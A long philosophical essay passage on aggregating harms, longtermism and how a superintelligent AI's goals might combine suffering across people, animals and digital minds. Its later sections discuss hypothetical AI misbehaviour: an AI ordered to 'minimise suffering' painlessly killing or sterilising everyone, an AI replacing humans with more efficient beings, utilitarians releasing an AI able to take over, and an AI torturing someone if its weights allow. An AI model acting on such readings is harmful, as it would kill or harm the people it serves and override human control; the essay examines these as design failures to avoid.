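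Lisa's choice is essentially the headache case with the headaches spread over several centuries. Changing the dates doesn't change what any rule implies, so anyone who thinks small benefits to future people can outweigh a death now has to defend full aggregation. Pointing to a larger future population won't persuade an opponent who thinks no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Sarah's choice is harder to classify because the benefit to each future person could be large. If the research succeeds, it may save them from something as bad as extreme poverty, or worse, but the research will probably make no difference to any of them.

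Greaves and MacAskill think people who aren't consequentialists should still accept their conclusion. They argue that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose one of the best options, provided it breaks no serious moral constraint and requires relatively little sacrifice from us. Heikkinen objects that this ignores how the stakes are divided between people. Preventing every broken nail in history might do more good in total than saving one life, but that doesn't persuade someone who thinks we should save the life.

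Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to count small benefits would excuse people from too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular person, and the same is true of someone who votes or reduces their carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people have a duty to act. These cases show that tiny benefits can create duties when no stronger consideration opposes them. But as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote, none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives.

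### Ten patients or a hundred million people

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a case in which large benefits are at stake on both sides. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for the only remaining treatment for ten patients, who will almost certainly survive with it and certainly die without it. Or he can fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. Each resident has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. On average, it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

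The patients have far stronger claims ex ante, meaning when claims are judged by each person's prospects beforehand. The treatment gives each patient almost a whole life, while the research gives each member of the public a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death. For someone with fifty years left to live, that chance adds an average of about thirteen minutes of life. Someone who compares claims one pair at a time will therefore fund the treatment. So will a supporter of limited aggregation, unless such a small reduction in risk is large enough to count against an almost certain death.

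Curran uses Voorhoeve's idea that we can't press a claim against another person if we would have to give it up to save that person ourselves. In her Risky Rescue case, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. Nobody else can help, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people would agree that Harry must cross. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death can't compete with a large one, just as a headache can't compete with a death.

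But a simpler explanation of Harry's duty is that the child has far more to lose than he does. His risk might still count, and if enough other people ran it too, their combined risk might outweigh the child's. Suppose that saving ten children required 100 million people to cross a road, each running a one-in-two-million risk of death. About fifty of them would die. It is hard to believe that they would have a duty to cross. Headaches are different because nobody dies, however many people accept one to save the children.

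Curran then judges the case ex post, by the harms that people end up with. Here it matters whether the risks are independent:

| | Each person's risk is independent | Everyone dies or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur funds the treatment | About 100 members of the public die | There is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that all 100 million die |
| Arthur funds the research | Ten patients and about 50 members of the public die | Ten patients die, and there is a 1 in 2,000,000 chance that all 100 million die |
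| Curran's ex ante verdict | Treatment | Treatment |
| Curran's ex post verdict | Research | Treatment |

If the risks are independent, Arthur can tell the patients that he expects about fifty other people to die unless he funds the research. He doesn't know who they are, but their deaths would be as bad as the patients', and there would be more of them.

An AI catastrophe would instead threaten everyone together. No possible outcome has fifty members of the public dying, so fifty is only an average. Curran therefore considers the 100 million possible deaths and multiplies the strength of each person's claim by one in two million, the difference that the research makes to the probability of those deaths. This makes each claim very weak again. Arthur also can't tell the ten patients that he expects to save anyone by letting them die, because he is 99.99995 per cent sure that the research will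 make no difference. Curran thinks that adding up such weak claims would be disrespectful to the patients.

A supporter of limited aggregation could try to avoid this result by asking whether the claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. One person's claim to avoid death is plainly relevant to another's, so all 100 million claims would count. Curran responds with the example of a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If we compared his death with their lost time before discounting for probability, their claims would be irrelevant and we could never open the route.

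That seems right about the flight path, but Curran's method also has a serious drawback, because many ordinary disasters threaten many people at once. A flood barrier may make no difference for centuries and then save a whole city. Curran accepts that her argument probably applies to much of what governments do about natural disasters, and that some readers will see this as a reason to reject limits on aggregation. She doubts that any moral theory can both protect people from large numbers of trivial harms and allow us to prepare for catastrophes.

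Following her verdict repeatedly can also lead to far more deaths than it prevents. Imagine that donors on twenty million planets each face Arthur's choice, and that the risks on different planets are independent. If they all fund the treatment, about twenty planets will suffer a catastrophe and about two billion people will die. If they all fund the research, about ten planets will suffer a catastrophe, which will kill about a billion people, and 200 million patients across all the planets will also die. Funding the research is therefore almost certain to save hundreds of millions of lives overall.

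### A hundred Texans or eight million New Yorkers

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reaches the opposite conclusion while keeping the claim that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In his example, a hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, but the usual ex ante and ex post versions of limited aggregation both imply that we should save the Texans.

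Francis first changes the case so that we can either stop a lottery that will kill exactly 800 New Yorkers or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Before the lottery, each New Yorker again has a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death. On the standard ex ante view, these risks are too small to count against Ted's certain death, so we should save him and let the lottery kill 800 people. Francis finds this conclusion incredible. We could avoid it by judging the case ex post, but he has a separate objection to that approach.

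Francis objects that the ex post view makes one person's claim depend on what happens to other people. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million broken fingers. Someone will almost certainly die if the lottery goes ahead, so an ex post view tells us to ignore the fingers. But if Bill were the only person in the lottery, the fingers would surely count, since we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this puts pedestrians at a tiny risk. Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. Francis thinks that if the fingers count against Bill's claim when he is alone, they should still count when other people have equally weak claims.

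He then applies this principle to New York. If a New Yorker's risk of death is relevant to Ted's death when 800 people are certain to die, it should stay relevant when the New Yorkers will all live or all die together, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. It follows that we should remove the risk to New York instead of saving the hundred Texans.

This leaves Francis with a puzzle. The risk to each New Yorker has to count against a certain death, but Bill's risk must not be strong enough to stop a broken finger from counting. His solution is to measure the strength of a claim differently for different purposes:

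- A claim adds weight to its side in proportion to the person's expected loss, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability.
- Whether a claim is too minor to count depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, without any discount for probability.
- Whether a claim can make other claims too minor to count depends on the person's expected loss.

A New Yorker might die, so her claim counts against a Texan's. Eight million such claims, each counted as a ten-thousandth of a death, add up to 800 deaths, which outweigh the Texans' hundred. A person with a headache risks nothing worse, so her claim still doesn't count against certain death. In Arthur's case, the rule favours the research by 50 deaths to 10. It also explains why Harry must cross the road, since his risk counts but is far smaller than the child's.

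Francis's rule has an odd result when nobody knows who will suffer the serious harm. If one random Californian is going to die, each Californian has only a tiny expected loss, so no one's claim to protection is strong enough to exclude migraines from consideration. Preventing enough migraines therefore takes priority over preventing the death. But if we knew who would die, preventing the death would take priority over preventing any number of migraines.

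Francis defends this difference with the example of in-flight entertainment. One estimate attributed 3.3 million deaths in 2015 to air pollution. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens and their equipment causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that airlines must do without them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if making them were instead certain to poison several known people with a rare allergy.

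People react differently to the two cases, but the deaths are equally bad, and the different reactions may only show that we care more easily about victims we can name. Still, Francis's rule seems better than Curran's for catastrophes. Under it, we don't have to ignore a danger to millions just because they would all die together, and headaches can't outweigh the agony of someone we can identify.

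Another defence of preparing for disasters is less useful to longtermists. Francis reports that Michael Otsuka suggests even someone who rejects all aggregation could support a government policy of saving the larger expected number, because the policy might be in everyone's interests beforehand. A New Yorker could one day need expensive treatment, and a Texan could face a disaster. But someone alive now can't benefit from a policy that only protects people born after 2200. According to Effective Thesis' *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, Heikkinen has tentatively suggested that strong longtermism should guide institutions and not individuals. That would need a different justification, because a policy that trades present lives for future ones is not in everyone's interests.

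A vast future population makes even less difference on strongly non-aggregative views, which deny that numbers count at all. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) compares malaria nets with research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Malaria is nearly certain to harm people soon, while misaligned AI may never harm anyone now alive. Moreno concludes that a strongly non-aggregative view probably favours helping people in the near to medium term.

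### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Even someone who accepts full aggregation may hesitate over very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But it will almost certainly fail, in which case the thousand people die and no one is saved. If the prize is large enough, maximising expected value means taking the gamble however small the chance of success, an implication philosophers call fanaticism.

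The problem of giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one doesn't depend on adding up benefits to different people. A single patient could face a similar choice between fifty good years for certain and a tiny chance of an unimaginably long and happy life. Heikkinen suggests that part of our discomfort with longtermist gambles may still come from our views about aggregation, because we hesitate to abandon someone we can certainly help.

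Rejecting fanaticism also has a counterintuitive implication. Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that resembles the spectrum argument. Their argument starts with a thousand lives saved for certain, then repeatedly makes the chance of success 1 per cent smaller and the number of lives ten times larger. Each step seems an improvement. After 2,750 steps, the chance is below one in a trillion. If "better than" is transitive, someone who rejects the last gamble must reject at least one step. At that step, no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, can make up for a 1 per cent reduction in the chance of saving them. Beckstead and Thomas call such a view timid.

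They also show that timid views lead to extreme caution in some cases and, like bounded views about headaches, make our choices depend on facts we can't affect. Hayden Wilkinson goes further than Greaves and MacAskill and defends fanaticism.

Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but they point out that many longtermist projects don't involve such small chances. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. People routinely wear a seat belt for a 500-mile drive or a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride to guard against a risk of death of only about one in a million.

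If the effect is proportional to spending, one donor's gift of $10,000 reduces the risk by only one in ten billion. It is hard to think of everyday decisions that depend on such a small chance. A rule that lets people ignore risks below 1 in 5 million would therefore excuse the donor from giving. But if 100,000 donors each reasoned this way, they would withhold the whole $1 billion and leave a risk that nobody thinks is small enough to ignore. The pile of pills raised the same difficulty. It seems better for each donor to consider their combined chance of making a difference, although that won't help when even the combined chance is one in a trillion.

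### Discounting later welfare

We could reduce the weight of future people by discounting their welfare. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an hour of agony a thousand years from now counts about a 21,000th as much as the same agony today. If agony is 6,000 times as bad as a headache, that future agony would matter less than one headache now.

Even a small discount removes nearly all the weight of people in the far future. Suppose the 100 trillion people are born at an even rate over the next million years, 100 million each year. A discount of 1 per cent a year reduces their combined weight to that of about ten billion people now, and more than 60 per cent of that weight comes from people born in the next century.

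There is good reason to discount future money, because future people may be richer and an extra pound does less for someone who is rich. But a headache doesn't hurt less because the person who has it is rich. An estimate of the expected number of future people already includes the chance that they never exist, so discounting their welfare for that chance would count it twice. The remaining reason to discount welfare is simply that it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

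Greaves and MacAskill cite many economists and philosophers who reject pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight just because it comes later. However, only 38 per cent of the specialists in one survey agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. The case against such discounting seems strong, because the person in agony would have felt the same pain if she had been born a thousand years later.

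A more plausible reason to favour people alive now is that we share a society with them, so we may be partial to them as we are to our friends. This partiality need not grow by a fixed percentage every year. Even if we gave each person alive now ten times the weight of a future person, 100 trillion future people would together count for 1,250 times as much as everyone alive now. Greaves and MacAskill think partiality is unlikely to justify a discount large enough to defeat their argument.

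### Does anyone lose by never existing?

Most of the benefit of preventing extinction comes from letting future people exist. If humanity died out tomorrow, about eight billion people would lose their lives. The 100 trillion who might have followed would never exist, so none of them would be made worse off. If only someone with a stake in the choice can have a claim, it is hard to see how people who will never exist could have one.

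Many people also believe in a procreation asymmetry. They think we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but that the happiness a child would have gives us no reason to create her. Total utilitarians reject this asymmetry.

This disagreement greatly changes the calculation. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If only the deaths of the eight billion people now alive count, that saves 0.008 lives on average, about a third as many as the same money spent on bednets. Longtermists can reach the figure of 100 lives only by counting people who would otherwise never exist.

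Heikkinen argues that limited aggregation would have problems even if existence were a benefit. Being brought into existence may benefit a person less than being freed from extreme poverty, so the claim to exist would be weaker than a poor person's claim to be helped. Preventing extinction would then combine Lisa's and Sarah's trades, since it gives each possible person a tiny chance of a more moderate benefit.

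Longtermists can avoid the question by looking for ways to improve the lives of future people without changing how many there are. Southan (2022), summarising a paper by Andreas Mogensen, notes that Greaves and MacAskill also make the case for longtermism this way. For example, a dictator might use advanced AI to keep his regime in power indefinitely. The population might be just as large as under a better government, but people's lives would be much worse. Heikkinen suggests that longtermists who accept limited aggregation could focus on the worst possible futures, in which people would have claims as strong as anyone's today.

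### People who owe their existence to the choice

Even when the number of future people stays the same, our choices can change who they are. A person would never have existed if her parents hadn't conceived her when they did. A major change in energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it may have changed the identity of nearly everyone. Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

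Suppose a government burns more coal, and people in 2300 suffer frequent headaches from the heat but still have good lives. If it had chosen cleaner energy, these people would never have existed, and others without the headaches would have lived instead. The people with headaches are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the definition of harm used so far, the government hasn't harmed them. It is unclear what claim they have against its choice.

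Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning has a clearly wrong implication for climate change. Most of the expected damage will affect people who haven't been born yet, and nearly any serious policy against it will change which people are born. If future people's welfare gave us no reason to act unless their identities stayed the same, governments would have little reason to prevent most of that damage.

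That reply gives us good reason to care about future welfare, but it doesn't show that future people have claims. The reason to choose clean energy might be impersonal, like Scanlon's reason not to flood the Grand Canyon. We would then still have to decide how to weigh it against the claim of someone in agony now. A future person whose whole life would be agony is easier to account for, because she can complain about her life even if we couldn't have given her a better one.

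The ex ante approach is also harder to apply when it isn't settled who will exist. Francis assumes that we know all the Texans and New Yorkers by name, but nobody can name the people of 2300. Heikkinen asks whether improving the future benefits the particular people who come to exist or gives a vast number of possible people a tiny chance of a benefit. If the second description is right, each possible person's prospects barely change, and an ex ante view might give little weight even to preventing a future full of suffering. That seems a good reason to count future agony even if we can't identify who would suffer it.

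Solving the non-identity problem wouldn't answer Curran's argument against longtermism, though, because she already assumes that future people have the same kinds of claims as people alive now. She thinks their claims are weak because we have so little power to change the distant future predictably. She allows an exception for projects that will almost certainly work, such as leaving money in a trust.

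### When could descendants justify a severe harm now?

Suppose the bystander can prevent either one person's hour of agony today or one of three harms to later people. To set aside the last three problems, assume that those people will exist whatever he does, that they will be the same people either way, and that their pain counts fully. The table shows whom he should help under each rule, assuming that someone who accepts a lexical threshold compares the expected number of agonies first.

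| What later people face | Full aggregation | Lexical threshold | Limited, ex ante | Limited, ex post | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain headache for each of a trillion people | Later people | Person now | Person now | Person now | Person now |
| A one-in-a-billion chance that ten billion people all suffer an hour of agony | Later people | Later people | Person now | Person now | Later people |
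| A separate one-in-a-billion risk of an hour of agony for each of ten billion people | Later people | Later people | Person now | Later people | Later people |

In the last two rows, later people would suffer ten hours of agony on average. The bystander can therefore choose to protect them instead of helping the person in agony now, without believing that headaches add up to agony. But he needs good evidence that he can reduce the later people's risk. If his efforts were just as likely to increase it, the expected benefit would be zero however many people there were.

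Inflicting the agony needs a much stronger justification. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument about high stakes only to actions that violate no serious moral constraint. In a footnote, they deny that longtermism would justify atrocities such as the guillotine, even if the French Revolution helped to spread liberal democracy. They think a near-absolute ban is more plausible for such serious wrongs. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

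An ordinary threshold on expected harm would offer a victim little protection. Suppose the bystander may torture someone to death only if the expected number of lives saved is at least a thousand. If he thinks the torture would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and he counts the 100 trillion people who might follow, the expected number is 100,000. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population, it is 10^15. Almost any cruelty would pass this test if someone could persuade himself that it had a slight chance of protecting humanity.

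A threshold for inflicting harm therefore shouldn't rely on expected value alone. The bystander should at least have to show that the torture will probably prevent a catastrophe and that nothing less cruel would work. This is stricter than Francis's rule for deciding whom to help, but it is consistent to let the bystander gamble with a donation while forbidding him to torture a woman on a similar gamble.

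To illustrate how badly such a gamble can go, Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. They would have known nothing of the benefits science would bring, and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. Their victims would certainly have suffered, while the intended good depended on beliefs about the future that now look wildly mistaken.

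## Leaving the weighing to a superintelligent AI

If a superintelligent AI could measure exactly how much every being suffers, it might find that an hour of agony is 6,000 times as bad as a ten-minute headache. It could also show whether Anna's headache is as bad as Ben's, how a lame chicken's pain compares with a person's, and whether most wild insects have good or bad lives.

A superintelligent AI might also settle whether insects feel anything, although we would largely have to trust its answer. We could check its readings of human pain against what people say, but insects can't tell us what they feel. If the AI relied on a theory of consciousness that we couldn't test, its estimate of a fly's pain would be only as reliable as the theory.

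Exact measurements would help a little with choosing a rule for combining harms. If the AI found a real gap between bearable pain and agony, a lexical threshold would look less arbitrary. But when a billion people have headaches, supporters of full and limited aggregation can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whom to help. And no scan of the woman whose blood contains the headache cure would show whether the bystander may torture her for it.

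### Three choices for the designers

Designers could try to avoid these moral questions by telling the AI to do what humanity wants. In 2004 Yudkowsky, who later wrote about the dust specks, proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and act on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a plan can't spare designers from making moral decisions, because society has no single overall view for an AI to discover. What the AI finds depends on three choices:

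- **Standing:** whose views count. Leaving out everyone under 15 would exclude about a quarter of humanity, and designers must also decide about future generations, animals and the AI itself.
- **Measurement:** how the AI finds out what each of them values.
- **Aggregation:** how it combines their values into one view.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve's survey about a nail disease and a fatal disorder shows how much the last two choices can matter. Most respondents said that no number of nail cures would be enough to take priority over treating the fatal disorder, so an AI that used the median answer would never put the nail disease first. An AI that averaged the answers would have to leave out "no number", which can't be averaged, and would get a finite number from the remaining answers. If the AI let patients vote for their own treatment, those with the nail disease would win whenever they outnumbered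 the dying.

The AI can't make these choices for its designers, because it would need a procedure for making them, and any procedure already includes some people and leaves out others. Baum's example is that women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if an AI asks only people alive now how much future people should count, future people will probably get little weight.

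Basing an AI's values on public opinion would also give people a reason to change who belongs to the public. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that they might do so through fertility policy or even genocide.

The designers of an AI that added up suffering without asking for anyone's opinion would face the same three choices in another form: which beings count, how to measure their suffering and how to combine it. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines values within a decision, from social aggregation, which deals with disagreement between people. Adding up headaches is moral aggregation, and polling people about headaches is social aggregation.

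Extrapolating people's views may not give a definite result anyway. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who have to do what ants would want. In one story, a council tries to determine what ants would prefer if they understood physics, and its members disagree about whether ants would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer isn't sure the question makes sense. A superintelligent AI might have options as far beyond our concepts as space travel is beyond an ant's. Suffering seems a more definite target, since a headache hurts whether or not the person who has it understands physics.

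### What "minimise suffering" could mean

Even so, an AI could interpret the order "minimise suffering" in at least three ways. It could aim for the lowest total suffering, the least suffering for whoever suffers most, or the fewest beings in agony. In this table, a headache counts as 1 unit of suffering, and a being is in agony at 6,000 units or more.

| Act | Who suffers afterwards | Total | Worst-off being | Beings in agony |
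|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two people, 10,000 units each | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| B | One person, 15,000 units, and 10,000 people with headaches | 25,000 | 15,000 | 1 |
| C | Four people, 6,000 units each | 24,000 | 6,000 | 4 |
| D | Nobody, because the AI has painlessly killed every sentient being | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A, B and C are available, the AI chooses A to get the lowest total suffering, C to help the worst off, and B to leave the fewest beings in agony. If D is also available, it chooses D on every reading. Changing how the AI combines different beings' suffering doesn't help, because the order gives it no reason to keep anyone alive.

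The philosopher Ninian Smart raised this objection in 1958, after Karl Popper proposed that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* describes a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought using it would obviously be wicked. He added that the killing might not even have to be painless, since a stabbing is brief compared with all the toothache and illness it would prevent.

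Popper probably didn't hold the view that Smart attacked. Smart noted that Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, which a ruler who killed everyone would presumably break. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader shouldn't attribute the view to Popper.

A more general reply is that ordinary utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has similar implications. Knutsson (2019) imagines someone who can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings, perhaps sentient machines, with slightly more total welfare. If only the total matters, he should do it, even if Earth is already a paradise. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, he should kill everyone without replacing them.

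An AI that included animals in its calculation might well conclude that total welfare is negative. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2, but caged hens −8 and −7, and hens are far more numerous.

Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He compares the first with putting down an injured animal, or with a police officer shooting someone who is about to attack. But most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in terrible pain nor a danger to anyone. His comparison of the two theories is more persuasive, and it means designers can't make the order safe just by adding happiness to it.

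Utilitarians often answer such cases by pointing out that killing is unlikely to have the best results in real life. A person who tried to destroy the world would probably fail and would cause great suffering in the attempt. A superintelligent AI might succeed, so its designers can't rely on this answer.

The designers could tell the AI to count death as a loss, as the widest definition of "suffering" does. The AI would then count the rest of each victim's life as a loss caused by Act D. But it could still prevent most future suffering by painlessly sterilising everyone, which would make many people unhappy but wouldn't shorten anyone's life. A separate ban on killing or sterilising people without their consent would rule out both plans, whatever total the AI calculated. The designers would still have to say which small risks of death the AI may impose, because even building a road creates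 some.

### Digital minds that gain more than we do

An AI told to maximise welfare might conclude that humans are a poor use of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider "super-beneficiaries", their less pejorative name for utility monsters. These are digital minds that would get far more welfare than we do from the same resources. They might take few resources to copy, experience years in days, or feel pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Shulman and Bostrom argue that total welfare would be much greater in the long run if such minds populated the world instead of life as we know it.

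Limited aggregation doesn't protect humans from this conclusion, and it could make their position worse. Suppose a digital mind has a thousand times a human's welfare range, and a mild headache takes up the same share of its range as of ours. If each of its headaches is then a sixth as bad as a person's hour of agony, seven would be worse than that hour, and they would count under limited aggregation if the cut-off is a tenth. As with Lohmar's high-welfare species, limited aggregation also implies that no number of humans in agony could outweigh one digital mind in agony, although 1,001 would be enough under the additive rule.

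Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. If welfare is proportional to resources, someone who cares only about total welfare gives up at most 0.01 per cent of what was possible. If digital minds helped to make a million times as many resources available as we have today, humans' 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times what we have now. But the minds with the other 99.99 per cent might later decide to take our share.

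Any exact split of resources between humans and digital minds is hard to justify. Suppose digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. A prioritarian who maximised the sum of the square roots of the two groups' total welfare would give humans about 0.01 per cent of the resources. If she used logarithms instead of square roots, she would give each group half. She would also have to explain why the groups that matter are humans and digital minds rather than nations or species of ant.

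### Should an AI's goals include animals?

The same reasoning about resources applies to animals. An AI that can change how many beings exist will consider how much welfare each kind gets from a given amount of food, energy and land. Suppose an ant has a millionth of a human's welfare but needs a ten-millionth of the resources. Ants then produce ten times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, so an AI that maximises total welfare should gradually replace people with ants.

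Opponents of writing animals' interests into an AI's goals think this makes the idea a danger to human survival. The AI would be indifferent between humans and ants only if its designers set an ant's weight at exactly a ten-millionth of a human's, and their only reason to choose that number would be that it gives the answer they want. The opponents would rather build an AI that serves humans, and let animals benefit through the many humans who care about them.

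Supporters of directly including animals reply that nobody would accept such an arrangement for people. If an AI served only the head of the company that built it, everyone else would have to depend on that person's kindness, just as animals would have to depend on ours if it served only humans. Factory farming suggests that our kindness is unreliable. An AI that served only humans might also spread wild animals to other planets, or run huge numbers of simulated minds, without regard for whether they suffered.

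The opponents' argument works against an AI that creates whichever beings produce the most welfare, but much less well against giving animals any weight at all. An AI could give weight to the suffering of existing animals without having any reason to breed ants in place of people. Existing insects could still outweigh existing humans in some decisions, so the designers would also need to limit what the AI may do to people for the sake of insects.

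### Utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that utilitarians at AI companies are putting humanity at risk. A forum post attributes it to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The essay starts from the utilitarian principle that equal welfare matters equally, whatever species has it. On that principle, if AIs could get more pleasure per watt than humans, utilitarians should want AIs to have the resources.

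The AI Frontiers essay warns that utilitarians at these companies might accept some risk of human extinction for the chance of a vastly happier universe. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians who thought this a terrible waste might release an AI that could take over. The essay doesn't claim that they want humanity to die out.

The essay's evidence about the companies is thin. It names influential staff, mainly at Anthropic, with ties to effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. But those ties don't show what anyone would do if human survival conflicted with total welfare. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but doesn't explain how he reached that figure.

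Several people answered the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, the forum discussion that followed. One pointed out that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about extinction, and that a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to stay in control, since AIs might feel nothing or mostly suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's welfare, so even someone who wants a universe full of happy AIs has to make sure AI systems pursue the right goals. There was also an objection to the essay's method, which was that slave owners would have disliked the conclusion that impartiality required them to free their slaves, too.

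Doubt about whether AIs can feel anything doesn't by itself protect humans. If digital minds have only a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, but would have a thousand times our welfare if they were, their expected welfare is still ten times ours. The better utilitarian argument is to wait, because humans can create digital minds later, when they know more, but a mistake that wipes out humanity is permanent. This argument weakens as the doubt is resolved, and would disappear if we learned for certain that AIs were sentient and happier than us.

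The essay instead recommends Eigenism, the view that each of us should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to us. The theory is Hendrycks's own, and Bentham's Bulldog had already criticised it in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Eigenism measures connection by similarity, and Hendrycks's illustrative figures imply that you should care about yourself roughly 360 billion times as much as about a foreign stranger. If agony is 6,000 times as bad as a headache, the bystander should then cure his own headache rather than spare 50 million foreign strangers an hour of agony.

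Eigenism could also go wrong if an AI applied it from its own point of view, because other AIs might be more similar to it than humans are. To prevent this, designers would have to specify whose connections count, which is Baum's question of standing again.

### When nobody knows which rule is right

Designers who can't agree on a rule could tell the AI to take several into account. One method is to maximise expected moral value. For each possible act, the AI multiplies the value each moral theory assigns to the act by the probability that the theory is right, and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total.

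Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the additive view is right and a 90 per cent chance that limited aggregation is right. It faces the two choices in the table, where a broken finger is as bad as 20 headaches. The stakes are how much would be lost by choosing wrongly, measured in headaches.

| Choice | Additive view | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent one hour of agony or a billion headaches | Headaches, with about 1 billion at stake | Agony, with 6,000 at stake |
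| Prevent one broken finger or two billion headaches | Headaches, with about 2 billion at stake | Finger, with 20 at stake |

In the first choice, the AI compares a tenth of a billion, or 100 million, with nine-tenths of 6,000, or 5,400. In the second, it compares 200 million with 18. It prevents the headaches both times, although it thinks the additive view is probably wrong. In the first choice, it would do so even if it gave that view a probability of 1 in 100,000.

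A supporter of limited aggregation could object to measuring the stakes this way. On her view, the wrong of leaving someone in agony to cure headaches may count for much more than 6,000 headaches. Adding a lexical view to the list could reverse the result, because even a tiny chance that agony has absolute priority would outweigh all the headaches. To stop one theory from dominating, the AI could rescale the theories so that the largest stake is the same for each. It would then prevent the agony in the first choice and the headaches in the second. But neither theory gives a reason to use that scale.

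Another method is to imagine that each theory has a representative who negotiates for it. If the representatives can't agree, they draw lots for control of both choices. The additive theory's representative has a 10 per cent chance of winning and the limited theory's has a 90 per cent chance, so on average they would get 10 and 90 per cent of what they want.

Both sides do better if they agree to prevent the agony in the first choice and the headaches in the second. The additive side gets two-thirds of what it had at stake, and the limited side gets over 99 per cent. They can see that they both gain without measuring their stakes in the same unit. The 99.99 per cent split between digital minds and humans could appeal to both sides for a similar reason.

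One drawback of bargaining is that the result depends on which choices the AI considers together. If it faced only the first choice, the two sides would have nothing to trade. The person with the broken finger could also complain that the AI gave up her claim in exchange for helping a stranger in a different case. Still, bargaining seems safer than maximising expected moral value, because a theory the AI considers very unlikely can't determine every decision merely by implying enormous stakes.

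Under either method, the designers still have to decide which theories to include, how likely each one is, and how to combine them. They also have to decide whether to include the ban on torture in the calculation or keep it outside. If they include it and give it only a finite weight, the AI will torture the woman if doing so cures enough headaches.
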